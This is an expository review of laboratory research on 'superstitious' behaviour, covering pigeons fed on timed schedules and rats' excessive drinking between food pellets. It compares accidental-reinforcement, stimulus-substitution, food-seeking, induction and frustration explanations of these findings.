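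The pigeons in the two experiments may also have been at different stages of training. Timberlake and Lucas estimate that Skinner's birds had perhaps one or two sessions, compared with more than 60 in the 1971 experiment. Skinner's birds also had longer meals and slightly longer waits between them. Skinner continued to defend what he had seen. In a later passage published by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that a pigeon fed every 20 seconds will "soon" show a ritual of unpredictable form. That could be true of the first sessions even if most birds would eventually have settled on the same terminal response.

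Skinner may also have been watching a different part of the interval. Timberlake and Lucas compared his descriptions with Staddon and Simmelhag's 1971 categories. They matched turning with quarter circles, thrusting the head into a corner with walking with the beak against the ceiling, and brushing at the floor with floor pecking. In Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons, all of these were interim activities, which food rarely followed. None of the responses Skinner described corresponds to pecking the hopper wall.

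However, the similarity in form doesn't show when Skinner's birds did these things. Timberlake and Lucas likened his bird's hopping to side-stepping along the wall, another interim activity in the 1971 study, but Skinner's recorder showed that the bird kept hopping until the food came.

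## Can chance pairings with food create or maintain a response?

Skinner claimed that chance pairings with food can create a response the pigeon was not making before, and that they can keep the response going afterward. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, frequent food might bring out a routine for reasons unrelated to chance, and chance pairings might then maintain it. Maintenance also matters in practice, because therapists who use free rewards could unintentionally prolong the problem behavior they want to reduce.

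### Four birds with the same routine

Timberlake and Lucas ran nine experiments to test whether chance pairings with food can create a response. In the first, they used Skinner's timing, offering food every 15 seconds for five seconds at a time. Each of four pigeons received 40 meals a day for 20 days in a chamber about 80 centimeters across. Every three seconds, an observer noted what the bird was doing.

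The four birds behaved almost identically. After a meal, a bird often circled away from the hopper. It then came back and moved along the hopper wall until the next meal, stepping from side to side, bobbing its head, swinging its outstretched neck, bumping the wall with its breast and scratching at it with its feet. Timberlake and Lucas called this "wall-directed behavior". It appeared within the first two sessions. One bird often stood nearly still beside the wall instead of moving along it. No bird pecked the wall.

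Most of the movements on Skinner's list appeared in this routine. Two of his birds had swung their heads like a pendulum, and here the birds shared that swing along with several other movements. Some scratched more and others swung their necks more, so an observer who recorded only each bird's most striking movement could have concluded that the birds had different superstitions.

The similarity among pigeons is evidence against chance pairings but does not rule them out. According to Cuellar's *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (1972), Herrnstein suggested that accidental reinforcement merely strengthens whatever pigeons already tend to do most, which could make them behave more alike. One way to test this is to make another response common before the free food begins.

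### A head start for turning or pecking

Timberlake and Lucas trained four new pigeons, two to turn in circles and two to peck the hopper wall, gradually lengthening the wait between meals. By the third day, each bird was earning 40 meals a session on a 15-second fixed-interval schedule. For 20 sessions starting the next day, food came at the same rate regardless of what the birds did. The observer did not know which birds had learned which response.

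The trained turning and pecking both declined quickly in these birds, although Skinner's feedback loop should have maintained them. Timberlake and Lucas report that the usual wall-directed behavior replaced them. The training had only a small effect on later behavior. The birds that had learned to turn moved around the chamber more and spent more time standing still beside the wall.

This is stronger evidence than the birds' similarity, because the experimenters had chosen which response would have the advantage. It is also evidence that chance pairings with food do not maintain a response, at least for these two responses after a few days of training. The retest of Skinner's extinction result is consistent with this, since those four birds also returned to the wall when food resumed.

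### Making food depend on the routine

If chance pairings sustain wall-directed behavior, making food depend on that behavior should strengthen it. Timberlake and Lucas took four pigeons that already had the routine and delivered food as soon as a bird had spent three seconds close to the hopper. A bird that stayed there could eat far more often than every 15 seconds. Three of the four still walked away after eating, and because the intervals between feedings were now shorter, they spent a slightly smaller share of their time at the wall.

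A second arrangement kept the number of meals constant at one per 18-second cycle. The bird got the meal as soon as it had been near the hopper for three seconds, or at the end of the cycle if it never stayed that long. The amount of wall-directed behavior did not change consistently, although two birds began it slightly earlier in the interval.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that reward was not the main cause of the routine. But if a bird was reliably at the wall by the end of each free interval, food already followed that behavior nearly every time, so the new rule could add few pairings. The experiment is more informative about walking away from the hopper, which the birds did under the first rule even though it delayed the next meal and gained them nothing.

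The next experiment reversed the rule. Four inexperienced pigeons received food every 15 seconds only if they stayed out of the area around the hopper, which they had three seconds to leave after each meal. All four still began to step, bump and bob along the wall, even though this made them miss food. One bird kept doing so, another soon switched to standing still off to the side, and the other two gradually replaced most of their movements along the wall with circling and bobbing toward the middle of the chamber.

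It is hard to see how accidental reinforcement could have created a response that canceled the next meal. Each bird had eaten about 30 meals while learning to use the hopper, before the rule applied. Those meals might have strengthened the birds' tendency to stay near the wall, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole set of movements in all four birds.

Reward did affect the behavior, however, since it declined in three of the birds. Timberlake and Lucas noted that the behaviors that replaced it had also appeared in the free-food experiments. They suggested that food brings out several feeding-related patterns, some stronger than others, so that when one is penalized, the next appears.

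### The missing pecks

Stimulus substitution also has difficulty explaining these birds' behavior, because its clearest prediction is that they should peck. All four free-fed birds in the 1971 experiment came to peck the hopper wall, and Timberlake and Lucas investigated why theirs did not.

They first shortened the meals to two seconds, as in 1971, in case a brief meal kept the birds closer to the hopper. Neither the four birds from the first experiment nor four new ones began to peck the wall regularly. They then tried four birds of a different strain, the White King. One pecked persistently below the hopper, and it pecked more when food came every nine seconds. It had earlier pecked at the rim of a hopper in the floor, and it switched to the wall when the food was moved there.

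Finally, they gave four White Carneaux pigeons, their usual strain, 50 sessions instead of 20. One began pecking the wall often at around session 20 and another at around session 45. Both had first spent days bobbing their heads in a lower, more horizontal posture. Even after they began pecking often, the observer recorded pecking in only about 20 percent of the samples, and both birds made other movements along the wall more often than they pecked.

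Timberlake and Lucas suggested that earlier researchers had seen more pecking partly because they typically used other strains. Strain cannot explain the 1971 result, because Staddon and Simmelhag's four free-fed pigeons were also White Carneaux. The amount of training also explains only part of the difference. The two late peckers had eaten roughly 800 and 1,800 timed meals before they began pecking, compared with 448 and 1,728 for the two inexperienced birds in 1971. Pecking started after similar amounts of feeding, but it became the main activity in 1971 and remained a minor one in 1985. The birds' age or sex, the larger chamber or the longer interval might be responsible, but the experiments do not separate these possibilities.

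Timberlake and Lucas also questioned whether the pecks were eating movements. Many were glancing contacts with the wall or sideways sweeps of the beak along the floor, like those a pigeon uses to dig through ground cover. The pecks in films of other researchers' birds were harder, but Timberlake and Lucas thought pecks that hard would scatter grain rather than pick it up.

### Looking for food

These observations led Timberlake and Lucas to propose that frequent food activates a whole system of food-seeking behavior. A pigeon looking for seed walks over a patch of ground, searches it by eye, brushes litter aside, grasps likely items and tests them in its beak before swallowing. They proposed that any of these activities can appear in the laboratory, depending on how soon food is likely to arrive and what the surroundings allow. The bird should search when food is not due for a while, and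 shift to activities closer to eating when food is due soon. Stimulus substitution in its classic form, by contrast, transfers only the response to food itself.

The account suggests that a pigeon that leaves the hopper and circles after a meal may be searching for the next patch of seed, since wild pigeons often feed briefly in one place and then move on. Other researchers had found that pigeons given water on a timed schedule stayed near the source after drinking. This fits the explanation, because water usually collects in one place while seed is scattered. If the timing of rewards alone caused the circling, it should have appeared with water too.

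In their last experiment, Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of the floor, which is more like feeding on the ground. Two of the four birds now spent most of the interval walking around the center and bobbing their heads toward it, as pigeons do when they search for scattered grain. A third circled at first but then spent most of each interval stepping and bobbing toward a side wall, and the fourth did some of both.

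The two circling birds support the food-seeking account, since the experimenters expected a hopper in the floor to bring out ground foraging. The other two are harder to explain, because they went to a wall with no food in it. Timberlake and Lucas could only suggest that something about a wall encourages these movements when food is frequent. They noted that the movements resemble those of young pigeons begging their parents for food and of females soliciting food during courtship, but left the question open. An account that can draw on foraging, begging and courtship can explain many possible results, and they acknowledged that theirs might be difficult to prove.

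They also considered a compromise in which food first brings out the routine and accidental reinforcement then maintains it. In that case, they argued, birds should start out alike and become more different as accidental reinforcement strengthened different movements in different birds. Their impression was that behavior instead varied more at first and then settled into the common routine, but they had not measured this precisely.

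### Keeping a response that once earned food

To test whether chance pairings can maintain a response, researchers usually teach a pigeon the response, then stop requiring it but keep giving food. Cuellar describes an experiment by Herrnstein and Morse, which Herrnstein reported in 1966. A pigeon was fed for its first peck at a lit disk after each 11-second interval (a fixed-interval schedule), with 40 meals per session. After nine sessions, the food came every 11 seconds whatever the bird did. Over the next 21 sessions, the pecking declined slightly but remained substantial.

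Neuringer (1970), in *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements*, used much less training. His inexperienced pigeons earned grain with their first three pecks at a key. For about 50 sessions after that, grain came on various schedules whether or not they pecked, and the birds kept pecking throughout. Neuringer concluded that superstitions are commonplace in pigeons. Cuellar cites a 1969 experiment by Fenner in which a single earned reward was enough.

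A letter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum* claims that responses which don't raise the probability of food don't occur reliably. Neuringer's birds are a clear counterexample. FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the result, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989, and records it as successful. Gleeson and colleagues also removed a possible flaw in Neuringer's experiment, where each peck flashed a light that might itself have become rewarding. In their experiment, a peck changed nothing the bird could see.

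Gleeson and colleagues also examined the time between pecks and food. The pigeons kept pecking even though food rarely, if ever, arrived immediately after a peck, which is hard to explain by close pairings. Food might strengthen a peck that came some time earlier, but an account based on accidental reinforcement would then need a limit on how long the gap can be. Without one, almost any response in the interval would count as paired with food.

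*Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, a review of this literature, reports that pigeons' key pecking often fell after the change to free food, in many cases nearly to zero. A defender of Skinner could attribute this to accidental reinforcement of some other behavior, but the review argues that this cannot explain every decline. The explanation is also difficult to test without a record of the competing behavior.

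Pecking a key is also a poor response for testing this question, because pigeons readily start pecking a key that lights up before each meal. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of 70 pigeons in Brown and Jenkins's original experiments did so within 160 trials. Pecking did not reliably appear in control groups where the light did not precede food. A key that does not signal food is a different case, so these results do not show that Neuringer's birds would have pecked without their three rewards.

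Timberlake and Lucas thought key pecking persists because training makes the peck part of the bird's natural feeding behavior, which frequent food and a conspicuous target can then bring out. They also thought extensive training might make pecking more dominant. Neuringer's birds received only three rewards, so for them the explanation has to rest mainly on the key as a target. This explanation does fit the two birds that had learned to peck a plain wall and soon stopped.

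### A detour to an invisible target

A better test of maintenance would use a response that hungry pigeons do not make on their own. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) ran such a test in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*. They blackened the heads of three inexperienced pigeons with shoe polish so that two cameras and a computer could track each head around the chamber. The computer defined an invisible sphere three centimeters wide near the rear of the chamber, slightly above the bird's normal standing height. The pigeon had to go there and raise its head to touch the sphere.

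Each bird first received free food every 15 seconds. It then had to touch the sphere for food on a fixed-interval schedule, in which the first touch after 15 seconds produced food, before returning to free food. Sessions in these phases normally ended after 60 meals. In the final phase, the birds received no food.

| Phase | Bird 1 | Bird 2 | Bird 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free food every 15 seconds | 10 sessions | 13 sessions | 10 sessions |
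| Food for touching the sphere | 19 sessions | 40 sessions | 13 sessions |
| Free food again | 20 sessions | 33 sessions | 27 sessions |
| No food | 3 sessions | 6 sessions | 7 sessions |

In the first phase, all three birds moved back and forth along the hopper wall and occasionally made a circular trip away from it after eating. None touched the sphere. Timberlake and Lucas's main observation, made with female White Carneaux, therefore also held for these males of other strains.

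When food again arrived regardless of what the birds did, they at first kept visiting the area around the sphere. In the second or third session, each abruptly returned to the hopper wall, and the two patterns then alternated. Eventually they combined into a sequence in which the bird moved toward the sphere after eating, then returned to the wall several seconds before the next meal. Birds 1 and 2 did this consistently. Bird 3 had almost stopped going toward the sphere by the eighteenth session, but the habit partly recovered over the next nine.

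Eldridge and colleagues concluded that training has a lasting effect on what a pigeon does early in the interval, while other factors determine what it does just before food. They interpreted Timberlake and Lucas's pretraining experiment the same way, arguing that the two birds that had learned to turn had neither stopped turning nor increased their wall-directed behavior. Part of this disagreement may be about categories, because Timberlake and Lucas count standing still near the wall as wall-directed behavior in their text but plot it separately in their graphs. Eldridge and colleagues also pointed out that these birds had no period of free food before training, so there was no way to know how much they would have turned without the training.

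The two teams also disagree about why the birds go to the wall. Timberlake and Lucas think food brings out the behavior. Eldridge and colleagues argue that being near the hopper actually helps the bird, because it reaches the grain sooner and has longer to eat before the hopper drops. This is true, but it doesn't explain the bumping and scratching, since a bird standing quietly at the hopper would eat just as soon. It also doesn't explain why pigeons approached the wall when doing so canceled their food, or why two of them went to a side wall when the hopper was in the floor.

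Eldridge and colleagues proposed that the detour toward the sphere was part of a superstitious chain. In such a chain, food directly rewards being at the wall, and it also helps maintain the detour because the detour regularly comes first. After the food stopped, the birds sometimes made one part of the sequence without the other. This is consistent with the proposal, since genuinely rewarded chains of responses break down in the same way.

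Pigeons already tend to leave the hopper after a meal, and weeks of training had taught these birds where to go when they left. A simpler possibility is that the meal remained a cue to go there, without accidental reinforcement. But the detour lasted through at least 1,200 free meals in each bird, and its recovery in Bird 3 is hard to explain as a habit wearing off. Eldridge and colleagues did not include birds that got free food but never soon after a visit to the sphere. If those birds had also kept visiting the sphere, the chain could not be the explanation.

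### Lights that do not affect the food

Morse and Skinner extended the idea of accidental reinforcement to signals in 1957. As Cuellar describes their experiment, a pigeon pecked an orange disk for food that became available about once every 30 minutes on average. Once an hour, the disk turned blue for a few minutes. The color had no connection with the food schedule, but pecking came to slow down in some cases while the disk was blue and to speed up in others. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2024), Morse and Skinner propose the name "positive sensory superstition" for the effect of a stimulus that happened to be present when food rewarded a response.

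The bird had to peck for food in this experiment, so its own behavior could create evidence for its mistake. Suppose it pecks less when the light is blue. If food becomes available during that time, the bird may not collect it until its first peck after the light turns orange again. Pecking then appears to work during orange but not blue. If the bird instead pecks faster during blue, it collects any food that becomes available then, which encourages it to continue.

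Cuellar tried to repeat the finding with two pigeons in 45 sessions. Food became available about once a minute, and a red light appeared four times a session for 30 seconds or a minute. Both birds pecked less during the light than just before it at some stages, and more at others. One bird's pecking usually changed in the same direction for several sessions, while the other's often switched between increasing and decreasing from one presentation of the light to the next.

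Both birds slowed down most when the light was new, before chance rewards could have taught them much about it, so they may just have been reacting to something unfamiliar. Cuellar accepted that there was an initial reaction and thought accidental reinforcement kept it going, but he had no comparison birds that saw the same light without the chance pairings. The changes of direction fit his explanation, but they would also be expected if pecking varied for reasons he did not measure.

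### Skinner's lecture demonstration

In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpt from *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner called the appearance of these unpredictable rituals a "surefire lecture demonstration". He was right that a ritual soon appears. Timberlake and Lucas saw one within two sessions, and all three of Eldridge and colleagues' pigeons developed one. But the form was largely predictable. Anyone who had seen a few of these birds could have guessed that the next would step and bob along the hopper wall, though not its exact mixture of movements. A demonstration with one pigeon can show an audience that timed feeding produces a ritual, but showing that the form is unpredictable requires a comparison with other birds.

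The table sets the main findings against the three accounts.

| Finding | Accidental reinforcement | Stimulus substitution | Food seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different birds develop the same movements along the hopper wall | Poor fit, unless all birds start with the same habits | Explains why birds are alike, but predicts pecking | Good fit, though the purpose of the movements is uncertain |
| Pecking replaces waiting with the head in the hopper opening | Poor fit, because food had more often followed waiting | Good fit, except for the long delay | Possible, since pecking is one of several feeding activities |
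| Trained turning and wall pecking fade when food becomes free | Poor fit | Fits the loss of turning, but not the loss of pecking | Good fit |
| Wall-directed behavior appears even when it cancels food | Poor fit for its appearance, though its later decline shows that reward matters | Explains approaching the food source, but not the other movements | Good fit |
| A hopper in the floor produces circling in some birds | No clear prediction | Poor fit | Predicted, but two birds still went to a wall |
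| Three earned rewards are followed by 50 sessions of key pecking | Good fit only if food can strengthen a peck after a delay | Partial fit, because pecking is a response to food | Possible, if the key acts as a target |
| A trained detour survives at least 1,200 free meals | Good fit, if food also strengthens earlier steps in a sequence | Poor fit | Partial fit, if training gave a natural departure its direction |

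## Why do rats on timed food drink so much, and is the drinking accidental?

If accidental reinforcement kept Gleeson and colleagues' pigeons pecking, food must be able to strengthen a response that happened some time earlier. Rats' drinking between food pellets is even harder to explain this way, because they do most of it soon after one pellet and long before the next.

### Three days' water in three hours

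The psychologist John Falk reported the drinking in 1961. His rats were short of food but not of water. They pressed a bar for small food pellets, which became available at irregular times, about once a minute on average. They could drink from a bottle whenever they liked. In sessions of a little over three hours, they drank on average more than three times as much as they normally drank in a day. Every rat did this, although drinking did not help them get food.

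Psychologists call the rats' excessive drinking schedule-induced polydipsia. It is the best-known example of adjunctive behavior, which is excessive behavior that an intermittent reward schedule induces but does not require.

Eating makes rats thirsty, but how much they eat doesn't explain how much they drink on timed food. Keehn and Stoyanov (1986), in *The development of adjunctive drinking by rats*, first gave eight hungry rats a pellet for every bar press. The rats drank only about 4 milliliters in a session of 100 pellets, usually in two drinks. Then a press earned a pellet only once a minute. The rats still got 100 pellets a session, but their water intake climbed over about two weeks of daily sessions. They licked no faster than before and took shorter drinks, but they drank more in total because they now drank after many of the pellets.

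Another early suggestion was that the rats drank because their mouths were dry. But *Control of Schedule Induced Polydipsia* (Falk, 1967) found that dry, solid food was neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. A dry mouth also couldn't explain why rats on the same kind of schedule run excessively if they have a wheel. Other researchers have reported that between rewards, pigeons attack, squirrel monkeys bite, and people pace and smoke.

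How much rats drink depends strongly on the time between pellets. In *Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?* (2018), Rick, Donaire and colleagues report that rats drink very little when pellets come in quick succession, more as the interval lengthens, and less again when it becomes very long. López-Tolsa and Pellón, in *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name!*, say the habit typically develops at intervals of 10 to 120 seconds.

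### The wrong end of the interval

Some of the first researchers to study the drinking thought chance pairings with food caused it. According to *Making Animals Alcoholic*, a history of this research, Falk objected that his rats drank immediately after a pellet, whereas Skinner's explanation required them to drink just before one. Falk drew instead on the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's idea of "displacement activities", such as a bird breaking off a fight to preen its feathers.

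This is a serious objection to Skinner's feedback loop. If pellets come once a minute and a rat finishes drinking 20 seconds after one, the next is still 40 seconds away. When it arrives, the rat has usually been pressing the bar or checking the feeder for some time, so the food should strengthen those responses rather than drinking. Staddon and Simmelhag saw the same difficulty with their pigeons' interim activities, which they considered related to adjunctive behavior.

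A defender of accidental reinforcement can reply that the rats might have first drunk late in the interval. Food could then have strengthened the drinking before something else moved it earlier. Testing this requires recording when rats drink while the habit is still forming.

Schaeffer and Salzberg (1973), in *Licking Response Distributions Associated with the Acquisition of Schedule-Induced Polydipsia*, tracked the drinking of one rat that received a free pellet every 50 seconds. At first the rat drank about equally throughout the interval, but by the end of the first session it drank mostly just after each pellet. Its water intake began to rise only after this shift, and reached its full level by the fourth session. Schaeffer and Salzberg concluded that accidental reinforcement could not be responsible, because the drinking had already shifted away from the time just before the next pellet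 when intake began to rise. The order of events counts against Skinner's version, but this was a single animal, and some of its earliest licks must have come shortly before food.

Keehn and Stoyanov's larger group changed in the same direction. As their rats drank after more of the pellets, they also began to drink sooner after each one, and this delay was still shrinking in the twentieth session. The habit was growing even though drinking started longer before the next pellet. However, the drinks became more uniform in length without becoming longer on average. Keehn and Stoyanov pointed out that responses usually become more uniform when reward maintains them, while Pavlovian conditioning is more often measured by a response growing in size, so they thought the drinking was partly operant.

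### Can food strengthen a response from half a minute ago?

Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón answered Falk's objection in *Adjunctive Behaviors Are Operants* (2013). They accepted that drinking happens well before the next pellet but denied that this puts it out of the pellet's reach. Pellón restates the argument with Gabriela López-Tolsa in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*. A pellet strengthens everything the rat has done since the last one, they propose, but it strengthens recent responses most, and its effect shrinks exponentially with time. The curve that describes this decline is the delay-of-reinforcement gradient. One way to write it is

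strength gained = *S* × (1/2)^(*d*/*h*)

Here *d* is the delay between the response and the pellet, *S* is what the response would gain with no delay, and *h* is the number of seconds it takes for the gain to fall by half. The smaller *h* is, the steeper the gradient, and the sooner food must follow a response for the response to gain much.

Killeen and Pellón's other main idea is competition. A rat can't drink and have its nose in the feeder at the same time, so the two responses compete for each moment of the interval. If their gradients differ, each response can predominate in a different part of the interval.

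Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking the feeder gains 100 points if the pellet arrives immediately, and that the gain halves with every 5 seconds of delay. Licking gains only 40 points with no delay, but its gain halves more slowly, every 15 seconds.

| Time until the pellet | Gain for checking the feeder | Gain for licking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100 | 40 |
| 5 seconds | 50 | 32 |
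| 10 seconds | 25 | 25 |
| 15 seconds | 13 | 20 |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 16 |
| 25 seconds | 3 | 13 |

The two curves cross about 10 seconds before the pellet arrives. If pellets come every 30 seconds and the rat always does whatever has gained more at that point, it will eat, drink until 20 seconds have passed, and check the feeder for the last 10.

The same numbers also roughly reproduce the rise and fall in drinking. With a pellet every 10 seconds, checking the feeder scores higher than drinking throughout the interval, and the rat hardly drinks. With a pellet every two minutes, a lick 10 seconds after one pellet is 110 seconds from the next and gains only about a quarter of a point, so drinking early in the interval gets almost no reinforcement.

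But drinking comes later in the example than it does in real rats. Licking gains 20 points at 15 seconds before the pellet and only 13 at 25 seconds, so drinking should be strongest in the middle of the interval, just before the rat turns to the feeder. In a one-minute interval, the best time to drink would be 40 or 50 seconds after the previous pellet. Keehn and Stoyanov's rats instead moved their drinking steadily closer to the previous pellet. Competition with feeder checks can explain why rats don't drink at the end of the interval, but something else must make them drink so soon after a pellet.

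This account is much closer to Skinner's than to Falk's. Only closeness in time connects the drinking to the food, and Killeen and Pellón hold that this is enough for the food to reinforce the drinking. If they are right, the drinking is a case of accidental reinforcement, and a reward can reinforce behavior that came much earlier than Skinner's examples suggested.

### Making the food depend on licking

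If food maintains the drinking, rats should drink less when licking delays or prevents food and more when licking brings it sooner, and experimenters have tested both predictions.

In *Some Effects of Lick-contingent Delays on the Development of Schedule-induced Polydipsia* (1980), rats received food once a minute as long as they didn't lick, and each lick postponed the food. Delays of a minute or more largely kept excessive drinking from developing. The operant account predicts this, because food could then never follow a lick by less than a minute. But rats that licked also ate less often, and rats drink less when food is very infrequent, which could also explain the result.

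A second pair of experiments in the same paper makes that explanation less likely. The delays stayed the same, but a lick now turned on a light that stayed on until the food came. With the light, rats developed the habit under delays that had previously prevented it. A tone helped less. The light had probably become a sign of food, so each lick was rewarded immediately even though the food came much later. If the delays had worked only by making food rarer, it is hard to see why a light would have made such a difference.

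Another experiment punished licking without making food rarer. In *Punishment of schedule-induced drinking in rats by lick-dependent lever withdrawal*, Pellón and Pérez-Padilla used rats that pressed a lever for food on a 30-second fixed-interval schedule and drank between pellets. Each lick now took the lever away for 10 seconds while the 30-second interval kept running. The rats under this rule licked less but pressed and ate as often as before.

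These experiments show that consequences can suppress drinking, but they don't prove that reinforcement by food created it. Most of Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons also cut back a routine when it made them lose food, though accidental reinforcement had probably not created that routine.

Pellón and Pérez-Padilla tested the argument about different gradients more specifically in *Response-food delay gradients for lever pressing and schedule-induced licking in rats*. They gave eight hungry rats a pellet every 30 seconds. They first taught the rats to press a lever by inserting it 10 seconds before each pellet was due and delivering the pellet as soon as the rat pressed. They then went back to delivering pellets regardless of what the rats did, and left the lever in place for nearly the whole interval so that the rats could press or drink. In some later phases, pressing shortly before a pellet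 was due delayed it, and in others licking did. This set a minimum gap between the response and food, which the researchers varied. Short gaps reduced pressing, but only much longer ones reduced licking.

This fits a steep gradient for pressing and a shallow one for licking. But rats mostly lick early in the interval, so a rule about the last five seconds would affect few licks and many presses. The difference may partly reflect when the rats made each response, as well as how much delay weakens the reinforcement of that response. Researchers later used the same method to compare licks with feeder entries in three strains of rat. The gradient was steeper for feeder entries in two strains and about as steep for both responses in the third.

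### Licks that bring food sooner

If reward controls a response, the response should also increase when it earns more reward. B. Álvarez and colleagues tested this in 2016 with rats that received a free pellet every 90 seconds. For some of the rats, every 10 licks shortened the wait by 20 seconds, so a rat that licked 30 times ate after 30 seconds. Each of these rats had a partner that received food at the same moments but whose licks had no effect. López-Tolsa and Pellón's article reports that the rats whose licks hastened the food licked about four times as much as their partners. Both groups licked early in the interval.

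In that experiment, a rat could finish its licks shortly before the pellet arrived. An unpublished experiment that López-Tolsa and Pellón describe lengthened the gap by making each rat wait 30 seconds for food after licking 20 times. By the end of training, these rats licked about 40 times a minute, while their partners, which again got food at the same moments, licked about 10.

So licking can act as an operant even when food follows half a minute later. This makes Falk's objection much weaker, because he had treated the gap as too long for food to have any influence. But ordinary schedule-induced drinking may not arise the same way. The partners are a better comparison, because any reinforcement of their licking was accidental, and they hardly developed the habit. López-Tolsa and Pellón attribute this to the partners receiving a pellet only about every two minutes. That interval is near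 the longest at which the habit develops, so the explanation is reasonable. Still, at that rate of feeding, accidental reinforcement did little by itself, and the extra drinking came from a real contingency between licking and food.

### Does the drinking start near the food?

López-Tolsa and Pellón think that rats first learn to drink shortly before the next pellet. As checking the feeder or pressing a lever grows stronger, it takes over the end of the interval and pushes the drinking back toward the previous pellet. This would explain why Keehn and Stoyanov's rats drank earlier and earlier in the interval, but Schaeffer and Salzberg concluded the opposite from their one rat.

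The evidence for it comes from another unpublished experiment, in which two groups of five rats received a free pellet every 30 seconds. One group received 60 pellets a session and the other received 30. In the first 60 intervals, the median wait between a pellet and the first lick was 22 seconds in the 60-pellet group and 16 seconds in the 30-pellet group. The wait later settled at about 10 seconds, including the time to eat.

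A shrinking wait is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rat's first lick tends to come sooner as it licks more often, even if it has no preference for any part of the interval. A rat that licks only once, at a random moment, will on average do so near the middle of the interval, or later if it has to eat first. More frequent licking could therefore account for the 16 seconds without any tendency to drink near the food. The 22 seconds is harder to dismiss, but the two groups did not differ reliably.

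Other experiments show that the drinking doesn't have to come right after a pellet. Rowan (1972) withheld water from five rats for 15 or 30 seconds after each pellet, on a 90-second schedule, and they still drank to excess. López-Tolsa and Pellón also describe an experiment in which pellets came every two minutes and rats had water only for the first 30 seconds of the interval or only for the last 30. Both groups developed the habit, and when the experimenters swapped the times, the rats shifted their drinking to the new times.

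This counts against any theory in which the pellet simply triggers a drink. But it doesn't clearly support the gradient either, because rats that had water right before the pellet drank less than those that had it right after, and the gradient alone predicts the opposite. López-Tolsa and Pellón suggest that visits to the feeder got in the way of drinking, which is plausible, since rats visit the feeder most right before the pellet.

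### Food as a signal to start

Competition between drinking and lever pressing also doesn't easily explain what happens when the lever is removed. J. Ardoy and Pellón trained rats to press a lever for food once a minute, with water available, and then took the lever away and made the food free. If pressing had been limiting drinking, the rats should have drunk more now that they had more time. Instead, they drank less for several intervals before their drinking recovered.

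Ardoy and Pellón propose that drinking and pressing had become links in a chain, and that the chance to press helped maintain the drinking that came before it. Chains that experimenters train deliberately do weaken in this way when the last step is missing. But a theory that allows two responses both to compete and to support each other can fit either an increase or a decrease in drinking after the fact. To be testable, it has to predict which will happen on a given schedule. López-Tolsa and Pellón partly address this by expecting competition to matter more at short intervals.

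Another of their experiments suggests that the preceding pellet has a direct effect. Rats pressed a lever for food on a 15-second fixed-interval schedule, drinking first and pressing later. On occasional trials, the interval lasted 45 seconds. The rats drank at the beginning, pressed most at about 15 seconds, and then pressed less once the usual time for food had passed. López-Tolsa and Pellón had expected the drinking to come back then, because pressing no longer kept the rats so busy, but it returned only after the next pellet. They now hold that food strengthens the pattern of behavior that led up to it, and also interrupts that pattern and restarts it from the beginning.

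The second effect would explain why drinking comes so soon after a pellet, which the gradient alone could not. It also makes the operant account much more like its main rival, induction, in which food directly brings out food-related behavior. In *Rethinking Reinforcement*, Baum (2012) proposes replacing reinforcement, which he calls "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect", with three basic concepts, including induction. In his view, food induces both the drinking between pellets and the visits to the feeder before a pellet arrives.

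Induction explains one result more easily than the operant account does. In 1977, experimenters replaced the pellets of nine heavily drinking rats with electrical stimulation of the brain, a reward that rats will readily press a lever to get. The drinking stopped immediately, and no schedule of stimulation brought it back. If any reward could strengthen whatever came before it, brain stimulation should have worked about as well as food. Supporters of the operant account reply that a reward has to be relevant to the response. That may be right, but then closeness in time is not enough, and part of the explanation lies in how food and drinking are connected in rats.

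But induction by itself doesn't explain why the habit took Keehn and Stoyanov's rats about two weeks to develop, or why licking increases when it brings food sooner. Baum accounts for the second finding with a separate concept, the correlation between behavior and food. Even López-Tolsa and Pellón, who favor reinforcement, say the choice between the two explanations is still open.

### Frustration, and the rats that don't drink

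In a third group of theories, the drinking is a reaction to frustration. A hungry rat eats one pellet in a place where it expects food, it becomes distressed when no more comes, and drinking relieves the distress. Rick and colleagues cite evidence that rats with access to water during intermittent feeding have lower levels of corticosterone, a stress hormone. Frustration can also explain why very long intervals produce little drinking, because a rat that seldom gets food has less reason to expect it.

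Rick and colleagues tested the idea with wheel running. Eight rats first ran down an alley that had food at the end only half the time, which should have taught them to persist despite frustration. Another eight found food every time. All 16 then received a pellet every minute while they had access to a wheel. The rats that had found food only half the time ran slightly more in the wheel midway through training, but the two groups did not differ reliably over the whole experiment.

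Experiments on food quality have also had mixed results. If frustration causes the drinking, rats should drink more when the food is better, and some experiments have found that they drink more between larger or more preferred pellets. But A. Martínez-Herrada and colleagues found in 2025 that rats drank more when they received their least favorite flavor. These rats also visited the feeder less, which left more time for drinking, as the competition explanation predicts.

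None of the three explanations settles why rats differ so much from one another. All of Falk's rats drank to excess, but in López-Tolsa and Pellón's experiment with 30-second intervals, only six of ten met a fairly modest criterion. *The development of compulsive coping behavior depends on dorsolateral striatum dopamine-dependent mechanisms* reports on 60 rats, some of which drank compulsively while others never took up the habit. The differences appeared early in training. The paper treats heavy drinking as a way of coping to which some rats are more prone. If accidental reinforcement is the cause instead, the rats that never took up the habit should have, by chance, licked less often near a pellet in their first sessions. Researchers could test that prediction by recording every lick from the first session on and comparing the record with how much each rat eventually drank.

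## Do people develop superstitious responses in the laboratory?

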